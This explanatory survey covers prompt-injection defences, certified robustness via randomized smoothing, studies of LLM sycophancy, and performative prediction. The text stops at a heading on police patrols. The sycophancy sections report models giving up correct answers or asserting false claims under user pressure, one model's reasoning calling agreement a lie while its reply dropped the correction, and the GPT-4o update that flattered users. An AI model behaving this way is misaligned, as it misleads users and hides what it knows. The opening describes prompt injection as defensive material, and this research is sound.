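Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour their own instructions or by marking outside text as data. Blocking known phrases helps less, since an attacker can keep rewording them. David C advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary software rules. Under one such rule, a model that reads a stranger's email loses access to any tool the stranger isn't allowed to use. Such limits matter even when attacks rarely work. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

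### Why ordinary tests cannot bound the worst case

A model's error rate on a test set estimates its average error on the distribution the test set came from. If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 random images, its developer can be 95% confident that the error rate on such images is below about 0.03%. The test gives almost no information about images that someone has picked because the model gets them wrong. Suppose the model misclassifies one in a billion small variants of a photograph. A test of a million random variants would have a 99.9% chance of finding none of them, but an attacker needs only one and can search for it systematically.

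Testing a model against known attacks is more informative but still proves little. Cohen and colleagues point out that when a model survives an attack, this shows only that the particular attack found no weakness. Researchers later used stronger attacks to break many defences that had seemed to work.

### Randomized smoothing

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried yet. Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g that comes with one:

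1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel of each copy.
2. Run f on all the copies.
3. Return the class that f gave most often.

Suppose f gives the top class to noisy copies with a probability of at least p_A, and any other class with a probability of at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the input smaller than

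R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter g's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the size of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two Φ⁻¹ terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a change of that size could alter 1,000 pixel values by about 5 each.

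The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. With two classes, a change of size d cannot lower the top class's probability below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a change of 0.3 leaves "cat" with at least Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or 75%, so it remains the top class. At 0.64 the bound falls to 50%, and the answer could change. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f.

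In practice, a program has to estimate p_A from samples, which limits the radius. If the model labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "cat", the lower bound on p_A is 99.3% at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If it labels all of 100,000 copies "cat", the radius rises to 1.9.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a guarantee out to a given radius. On ImageNet, the 2019 results were:

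| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A larger σ extends the radius but hides detail in the image, which is why ordinary accuracy falls too.

### The limits of certification

The theorem guarantees that an answer will not change, but the answer may still be wrong. If f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a pug photo "swing", the method certifies "swing". The basic version covers only changes with a small ℓ2 norm. Rotating a photograph slightly can exceed that limit, because many pixels change a lot even though a person sees the same object. The method also does not help with poisoned training data, since it takes f as given.

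*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes smoothing as the state of the art in certification. Smoothing works on any network, while most other methods work only on networks much smaller than those in use. It has also been extended to other kinds of change, including some geometric ones. But it typically needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, and it was made for classifiers, so it doesn't directly cover a chatbot's free-form answers. Researchers are trying to reduce the computation, as in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), and to replace the single noise level, as in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

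The guarantee can also understate a model's robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) attacked a smoothed detector and found that its measured robustness exceeded its certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because measured robustness counts only cases that the detector got right before the attack. The attacks were also designed against a different model, and stronger ones might have succeeded more often.

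### Models that abandon correct answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Ordinary messages can trigger it, because an assistant has to be responsive to users to be useful. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that in a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues, ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks when asked only "are you sure?"

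Current models also give way, especially in long arguments. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who is certain of something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. This user never concedes and makes a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. A conversation counts as a collapse only if the tested model asserts the false claim as its own view, without conditions. The table gives the percentage of 100 conversations that ended this way:

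| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 62 |

For false facts, the figures include 2 to 8 conversations per model in which the first answer was already wrong. Without those, the 25-turn rates still range from 64% to 97%. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, which may have affected its own result, though its verdicts matched a human's in 88% of a sampled set. Few people argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are probably closer to ordinary use.

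The models often gave way even when their reasoning still contained the correct position. Tang and colleagues found this in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed where they could read the reasoning. In the traffic-light case, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left it out. A method that looks for missing knowledge would not flag such an answer.

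High initial confidence doesn't reliably prevent a model from abandoning a correct answer when a user challenges it. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged small open models' answers to multiple-choice questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Qwen3 4B abandoned 11% of the correct answers to which it had initially assigned at least 90% confidence.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and reported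 that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, automated evaluations looked good and a small trial suggested users liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. The trial was poorly suited to finding the fault because it measured users' approval, which a model can win by flattering people without being more accurate.

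Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, which rewards the answers people like. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) by running three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised only four of the nine scores, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On mathematical and medical questions, users' rebuttals turned 43% to 68% of the final models' correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 59% to 78% straight after pretraining.

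These results don't contradict OpenAI's account. Approval ratings can amplify a tendency that a model already has from its earlier training.

### When pushback improves accuracy

A model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake. Lee measured both effects. If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, accuracy changes by

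(1 − a)c − ak

Pushback therefore helps when a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3 4B, the result depended on how long a reply the model could write before giving its final answer:

| Reply limit | Accuracy before | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76% | +5.7 points |

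The small loss with short replies could be due to chance, but the gain with long replies is unlikely to be. In a long reply, the model could work through the question again. At the same rates, a model that was usually right would get worse, losing about 8 points if it started at 90% accuracy.

*Not One Belief* (2026) found instead that empty challenges lead models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones. The type of question may explain the difference. Further thought can help a model choose among four listed options, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

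Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show that models can change their answers for different reasons. They replayed conversations with eleven commercial models, with and without a line of pushback. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 70% to 91% of replies under most polite challenges, up from 15% without a challenge, and at least 85% of the challenged replies with calculations reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing its work, and when the user stated a contrary opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

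The wording of the pushback changed which models looked sycophantic. On moral questions, a user's contrary opinion raised the rate of switching answers by 38 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 13 for Haiku 4.5. A mild challenge that named no alternative raised it by 5 points for GPT-5-mini and 22 for Haiku 4.5. A single sycophancy score would not show that the order of the two models reversed.

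### How much a challenge should count

Bayes' rule gives the right response to pushback. The odds that the answer is right should be multiplied by

P(challenge | answer right) / P(challenge | answer wrong)

Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, or odds of 4:1. If the user would challenge any answer, the challenge is not evidence of an error, and the model should remain 80% sure. If users challenge 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a challenge is three times as likely when the answer is wrong. The odds fall to 4:3, or 57%, so the model should keep its answer with less confidence. If the user instead presents a document that is 19 times as likely to exist if the answer is wrong than if it is right, the odds fall from 4:1 to 4:19, or 17%, and the model should change its answer.

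*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models' changes in confidence with Bayes' rule. Each model chose which of two latitudes was right for a city, then received advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to 63%. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its own first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.6 times as far as the rule allows. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice provides no information, yet Gemma usually switched to that adviser's answer if its initial confidence was below about 77%.

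When shown its first answer, Gemma switched after opposing advice in 39% of cases, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 points, although its earlier choice was not new evidence.

Models also have to judge whether apparent evidence is real. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that rebuttals with citations caused the highest rate of changes from right to wrong answers, while simple rebuttals caused the highest rate of changes from wrong to right. A model should give a citation little weight until it has checked what the source says.

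### Why firmness is not a cure

A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on a test of how often models abandon correct answers, but it would also ignore corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured abandoning correct answers and correcting wrong ones separately in four small open models. When a user merely suggested a wrong answer, the models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their correct answers. When the models received a reference note with relevant evidence, they corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers. Presenting the same note as the user's opinion lowered the correction rate to between 40% and 56%.

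The researchers then trained the models to hold correct answers under pressure. This worked for three of the four models, but it also made them worse at learning from evidence in nine of the twelve pairings of these models with question sets. On a fact-checking set, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of abandoning correct answers fell by 33 percentage points, but its rate of correcting errors from a reference note fell by 54 points. Lee found a similar tradeoff when adjusting Qwen3 4B's internal activations. At the strongest setting, the model abandoned no correct answers, but it corrected only 1.5% of its wrong answers, down from 13.8%, and its accuracy did not change.

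*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested seven assistants and found that a model's willingness to change its answer did not by itself make it good at accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones.

The tradeoff is common but doesn't always occur. On questions about obscure facts, the same training for firmness cut Llama 3.1's rate of abandoning correct answers by 42 points and raised the rate at which it corrected wrong answers when given evidence by 10 points. Ma and colleagues also trained models on both kinds of example together. This reduced the conflict, but each of the four models still had at least one question set on which the two abilities did not both improve.

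## Predictions that change what they predict

In performative prediction, a model's output changes the data it predicts, whereas a user who manipulates a model can change its output by insisting that a correct answer is wrong. Performative prediction doesn't require anyone to game the model. Drivers who avoid the bridge after a jam warning change the traffic that was predicted, but they only want to get home. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where it refers to sentences such as "I apologise", which perform an act instead of describing one.

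### Whether a published forecast can come true

Economists recognized this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast published with enough authority would change economic activity and so become wrong. He compared this to Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty on the train to Dover. If Holmes expects Moriarty to wait at Dover, he should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can foresee that, so Holmes should stay on the train, and the reasoning never ends.

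Two papers showed in 1954 that a published forecast can come true even if it affects the outcome, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on elections. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, presents their shared argument in its simplest form. Let ŷ be the published forecast, a number from 0 to 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. At least one such forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

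The proof uses a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. The curve for R starts on or above the diagonal, because no outcome is below 0, and ends on or below it, because no outcome is above 1. If R is continuous, the curve must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

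For example, suppose some supporters stay at home when their candidate looks safe, so that a candidate forecast to win a share ŷ of the vote receives 0.66 − 0.2ŷ. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 54%. If the pollster publishes 54%, the candidate gets 55.2%. If the pollster publishes 55%, the candidate gets 55%, and the forecast is correct.

*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) describes how John Muth's influential 1961 work on rational expectations built on these proofs. It also cites Henshel's 1995 objection that the theorem rarely applies because social reactions are seldom continuous. In the bridge example, the reaction would be discontinuous if drivers switched to the tunnel whenever the app put the chance of a jam at 50% or more. Any forecast below 50% would then lead to a certain jam and any other forecast to a clear bridge, so no forecast would be accurate.

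Choosing the forecast at random avoids this problem. If the app picks 49% or 50% by tossing a coin each day, the bridge jams on about half of the days, which matches the average forecast to within a percentage point. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that a calibrated random forecaster exists however people respond, and that a learner can often find one about as efficiently as in ordinary prediction. But the calibration holds only when similar forecasts are grouped together, because the bridge jams on every day the app picks 49%.

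### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A prediction is self-defeating if raising it lowers the outcome, as with the jam warning. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of an employment office that predicts who will be out of work for a long time. People with high predicted risk are more likely to get a place on a training programme, and if the training works, they find jobs sooner than the model predicted.

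A prediction is self-fulfilling if raising it also raises the outcome. Suppose a bank puts an applicant's risk of default at 5% and charges a low interest rate, and 5% of such borrowers default. If the bank had put the risk at 15% and charged more, the higher payments might have caused 15% to default. The bank's records would then confirm whichever forecast it had used. This cannot happen when a prediction is self-defeating, meaning that raising it lowers the outcome. If the outcome changes continuously with the prediction, exactly one forecast can come true, because a falling curve crosses the line where prediction equals outcome only once.

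Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank could avoid the problem by predicting the risk of default at each interest rate. But it would need to know how similar borrowers fare at rates it has not charged them. Applicants who change their finances to suit the model are harder to deal with.

### The distribution map and the biased coin

The 1954 papers concerned a single public forecast. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and that prediction can affect the person's features as well as their outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field, represents these effects with a distribution map, a function D(θ) that gives the data distribution resulting from deploying the model with parameters θ.

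Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on its own data:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest PR(θ) of all models. A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data θₛ produces, which means θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ, with the data held fixed. A developer who retrains a stable model on its own data gets the same model back.

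Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The model's forecast for heads is 1/2 + θX, while the actual chance is

1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the coin's natural bias and ε is the strength of the feedback. Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. When X is +1, the model forecasts a chance of 50% plus θ, and the actual chance is 70% plus a tenth of θ. X = −1 is the mirror image.

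A developer who trains on data from before deployment sees heads 70% of the time when X is +1, and sets θ to 0.2. Deploying this model raises the chance to 72%, so retraining gives θ = 0.22. That raises the chance to 72.2%, and the next round gives 0.222. The sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.2222, which is the stable model. The optimal model is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. The table splits the squared error of each model into the part that comes from the coin's randomness and the part that comes from a wrong forecast:

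| Model | Forecast when X = +1 | Actual chance | Error from chance | Error from a wrong forecast | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback, θ = 0.2 | 70% | 72% | 0.2016 | 0.0004 | 0.2020 |
| Stable, θ ≈ 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 | 0 | 0.2006 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.25 | 75% | 72.5% | 0.1994 | 0.0006 | 0.2000 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated. The optimal model overstates the chance by 2.5 percentage points but has a lower loss, because its exaggerated forecast pushes the coin further from 50% and makes it easier to predict. This reduces the loss by about twice as much as the forecast's error adds. If the forecast could not affect the coin, reporting the true chance would minimize the expected squared error.

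### When retraining settles down

Retraining the coin model worked quickly because the feedback was weak. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The three quantities have the following meanings:

- **ε, the sensitivity of the data.** If the parameters change by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most ε. The distance is the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
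- **β, the smoothness of the loss.** If a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β.
- **γ, the curvature of the loss.** A large γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum, so it takes a large change in slope to move that minimum far.

If two models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε. This changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which moves the minimum by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most that ratio. For the coin, the ratio is 0.1, so the distance shrinks tenfold every round. With a ratio of 0.9, a tenfold reduction could take 22 rounds.

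Retraining can fail if the ratio is 1 or more. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the delay on a bridge, and the actual delay in minutes is 10 − 1.5 times the forecast. A forecast of 4 minutes would come true. But if the app starts at 5 minutes and then always forecasts the last delay it observed, its forecasts are 5, 2.5, 6.25, 0.6 and 9.1, moving further from 4 each time. Retraining may therefore never reach a self-consistent forecast, even though the 1954 theorem guarantees that one exists.

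The other conditions matter too. If the loss has no curvature, retraining can alternate between two extreme models forever, however weak the feedback. Retraining can also fail if the slope of the loss changes abruptly with the data. If the data change suddenly when the model crosses a threshold, there may be no stable model. In the earlier example, drivers avoid the bridge at any forecast of 50% or more, so an app that retrains on the latest day alternates between forecasts of 0% and 100%.

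### Learning and steering

There are two ways for a model to have a low performative risk. It can fit the existing data well, or it can change the data into something easier to fit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering, and separate them with an identity. If φ is the current model and θ a possible replacement,

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the brackets measures learning, and the brackets measure steering. Suppose the stable coin model is in use and the developer considers switching to the optimal one. On the current data, the optimal model's loss is 0.2014, higher than the stable model's 0.2006. Steering then lowers the optimal model's loss by 0.0014, to 0.2000. Retraining minimizes only the learning term, so it would never produce the optimal model.

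A video platform steers in this sense when it predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes them more likely to watch it. This makes the prediction more accurate, but the viewer is not necessarily better off.

Perdomo's example shows how far accuracy and benefit can diverge. The chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher ones. A forecaster who randomly picks between 50% and slightly more is calibrated and stable, yet has a squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Always forecasting 0% gives an error of only 0.01, because the event then happens 1% of the time. Always forecasting 100% gives the same error. If the event is a student's graduation, almost nobody graduates under the first of these two policies and almost everybody does under the second. A school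 that cares about graduation would need a loss function that includes it.

Retraining can also lead steadily to the worst model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved this with a formula that one can read as a business decision. A streaming service chooses how heavily to promote a genre, on a scale from 0 to 10, and demand becomes 0.75 times the promotion. The service earns promotion × demand and pays promotion²/2. Each time it retrains, it treats the latest demand as fixed and picks the most profitable promotion for it:

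| Promotion | Resulting demand | Actual profit | Next promotion | Profit expected from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 16 | 6 | 18 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| 4.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 5.7 |

Each change looks like an improvement when judged on the existing data, but it lowers profit. Promotion and profit both shrink towards zero. Zero promotion is the stable point and the least profitable choice, while the best choice is a promotion of 10, which yields a profit of 25. The condition for convergence holds here because β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.75. The formula gives the same result whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

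Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. This bound is reassuring if L is small. For the streaming service, L is 10 and the bound is 15, which is more than the whole range of possible promotions.

Finding an optimal model is therefore a different task from retraining. A developer can deploy slightly different models and compare their results, or first estimate the distribution map and then calculate the best model from it. Miller and colleagues showed that when ε is below γ/(2β), and under a further condition on how the data respond, the performative risk has only one minimum, so small experiments lead to it. Above that threshold, they may lead to a model that is worse than the optimum. A developer can check that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but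 checking that it is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would produce, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out.

### Stability when the feedback is strong

If retraining fails because the ratio εβ/γ is too high, a better algorithm might still find a stable model. This is easy with one parameter. The navigation app could try a forecast, see whether the actual delay was longer or shorter than predicted, and keep halving the range until it reached 4 minutes.

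With many parameters, there is probably no efficient method that always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proved that once the ratio exceeds 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which computer scientists do not expect any efficient algorithm to do. The change is abrupt, since for a tolerance of 0.001, problems with a ratio of no more than about 1.07 can already be this hard, even if the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly. A developer could lower the ratio by adding a penalty that increases the curvature of the loss, but according to the paper, this may remove the meaningful stable models.

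These results concern a single model. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) show that stability becomes achievable if the developer can choose at random among several models. Their method uses "no-regret" algorithms, which are learning algorithms whose average loss eventually comes close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The developer runs one of these algorithms, keeps every model it deploys, and picks one of those models at random for each new case. This mixture is stable in the sense that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data these models produced. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond.

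In the bridge example, if the app starts with a forecast of 50% and fits each new forecast to all past days instead of only the latest one, its forecasts are 50%, 0%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43% and so on. They approach 50% instead of swinging between 0% and 100%. Forecasts also converge when several navigation apps influence the same traffic. An earlier guarantee for that setting required the apps' combined influence to be small, a condition that is harder to meet with more apps.

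This approach can require many deployments, and a large platform might be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), a follow-up paper by Farina and Perdomo, reduces the number to roughly d × log(1/tolerance), where d is the number of parameters. For 10 parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, that is about 70, compared with a million for the earlier method, which scales as 1/tolerance² for a general convex loss. Both figures leave out constants, so they indicate only the scale of the reduction. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, at high accuracy, no method can do much better in the worst case.

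If the ratio εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of the models in the new method's mixture to get a single stable model. But the method assumes a convex loss, which large neural networks do not have. It also needs a number of deployments proportional to d, which would be impractical for a model with billions of parameters. A stable mixture can also be bad, as Perdomo's calibrated forecaster showed.

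### Outside changes and memory

One objection to the framework is that it assumes a fixed distribution map, unaffected by earlier deployments. Perdomo and colleagues state that deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution of data. But a new road changes traffic whatever the app predicts, and drivers who have followed several bad forecasts may start to ignore the app.

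Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, allow for outside changes by mixing two sources of data:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

Here Pₜ is a distribution that changes over time regardless of the model, and αₜ is its share of the data. If α is constant, the condition for retraining to track the stable model loosens to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), because only part of the data responds to the model. Suppose half of the delays in the app's data come from days when the forecast doesn't affect traffic, and that delays on those days average 4 minutes. The ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the forecasts now go 5, 3.25, 4.56 and 3.58, converging to 4.

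However, the stable model changes whenever outside conditions do. Lee and Zrnic compare retraining with always using the current stable model, and show that the total extra loss from retraining is at most a constant plus an amount proportional to the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining therefore works well if outside conditions change slowly, but it can constantly lag behind the stable model if they change fast.

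Memory requires a different extension. In a model that Brown, Hod and Kalemaj proposed in 2022, the data move only part of the way towards their new distribution in each period:

Dₜ = (1 − α)Dₜ₋₁ + αD(θₜ)

This suits a music service, whose listeners' tastes reflect years of recommendations as well as the latest ones. If α is 0.25, a developer who measured the effect of a new recommendation model after one period would see only 25% of its eventual effect. That share rises to 44% after two periods and 90% after eight. Brown and colleagues proved that retraining still converges under suitable conditions. Other researchers have modelled the loss of trust that follows inaccurate predictions.

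Farina and Perdomo extend their no-regret result to data that depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. The guarantee is limited because it compares the deployed models with the best fixed alternative only on the data that actually occurred. If the music service had used that alternative from the start, its listeners would have heard different songs and might have developed different tastes.

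## Measuring performative effects and judging forecasts that have them

A developer rarely knows how people would respond to every possible model, but can often measure how they respond to one change. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses such measurements to estimate how much a firm can change people's behaviour or outcomes through its algorithm's decisions.

Let z(u) be some fact about person u, such as whether they click a link, and let z_f(u) be what that fact would have been if the firm had taken action f. The firm's performative power is

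P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where dist measures the size of the change. If a recipe app could switch to any of three layouts, and these would change the number of meals its users cook each week by an average of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, its performative power is 0.3. Because P is a maximum, measuring the effect of any single layout gives a lower bound. The number also depends on which actions, people and outcomes the investigator includes, and it measures the size of an effect but not whether the effect is harmful.

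Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm with little performative power (P) has little to gain from steering. If it simply trains on existing data, its loss is at most 4LP above the lowest it could achieve, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data.

Competition reduces this power. In the earlier lending example, approval was worth 1 and each point of credit score cost 0.02, so applicants would raise their scores by up to 50 points to reach the lender's cutoff. If they could get a loan elsewhere that was worth 0.6 to them, approval from this lender would be worth only 0.4 more, and they would raise their scores by at most 20 points. In a simple model with two identical lenders, neither of which will lend at a loss, neither lender has any power, because one that raised its cutoff would lose its applicants to the other.

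### Search results and advertisements

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power with a randomised experiment on search engines. They had no access to the engines' algorithms, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it. For each search, the extension picked an arrangement at random, such as one with the top two results swapped or the advertisements hidden. Over five months, 85 volunteers made about 57,000 clicks during their ordinary searches, nearly all on Google.

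Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut it to about 16%. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, so if a search engine learned from clicks, they would seem to support almost any order it used. The clicks still carried some information about quality, because the result Google had ranked first got more clicks in the top position than other results did when they were placed there.

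The largest effect came from combining a lower rank with advertisements and Google's Shopping box, a panel of product pictures. The researchers measured this on searches where the box normally appears, which produced only 3.2% of the clicks:

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|
| Adding the Shopping box | 23% |
| Adding the box and advertisements | 44% |
| Adding the box and moving the result down one place | 53% |
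| Adding the box and advertisements and moving the result down one place | 66% |

These changes resemble the conduct for which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. Google had demoted rival price-comparison sites in its results while displaying its own service prominently. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate how much of a rival's traffic Google could redirect. If 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two results, and the average loss there is 53% (0.8 × 66%), Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53). Replacing the 66% with 44%, the loss from demotion alone, gives about 20%.

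The volunteers were people the researchers knew or contacted by email, so the exact percentages may not hold for all users, but the Commission had reported an effect of similar size in the UK for a move of two places. The experiment also measured only immediate clicks. If a search engine permanently put worse results first, some users might learn to scroll down or switch to a competitor.

For advertisements, the evidence is observational. Hardt and colleagues take an estimate from Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), who compared advertisements that narrowly won the top slot with ones that narrowly missed it. The second slot averaged 0.0233 clicks per display, and the top slot brought 0.0048 more, an increase of 21% but only 48 extra clicks in 10,000 displays. This estimate is a lower bound on the search company's power over clicks, provided that the advertisements one person sees don't affect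 what others click.

### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

Unlike a search engine, which changes clicks directly, a risk score changes an outcome only if someone acts on it. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that predicted which pupils would fail to finish high school on time. Schools were supposed to help the pupils it labelled high-risk. If that help had worked, some of those pupils would have finished on time, making the predictions about them wrong.

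In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the scores of about 215,000 pupils. The system ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and under 70% of those at high risk.

To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers used the fact that the system assigned them by a cutoff. Pupils just on either side of a cutoff are almost alike except for their label, so a jump in graduation rates there is probably an effect of the label. This is an observational method called regression discontinuity:

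| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

The data therefore do not establish whether the labels helped. A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The estimates also apply only to pupils near the cutoffs. An earlier randomised trial in 73 schools found that a warning system slightly reduced chronic absence in its first year, with no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades.

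The result may have been weak because a risk score doesn't specify what a school should do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. Individual scores may also have added little to what schools already knew. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing pupils by the characteristics of their school and district would have worked just as well.

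The scores were badly calibrated and consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating. Among White pupils with a score of about 35%, roughly 80% graduated. Most of the error probably came from the model. Successful help could also raise graduation rates above the forecasts, but an effect of around 5 points could not account for a gap of 45.

### Police patrols and recorded crime

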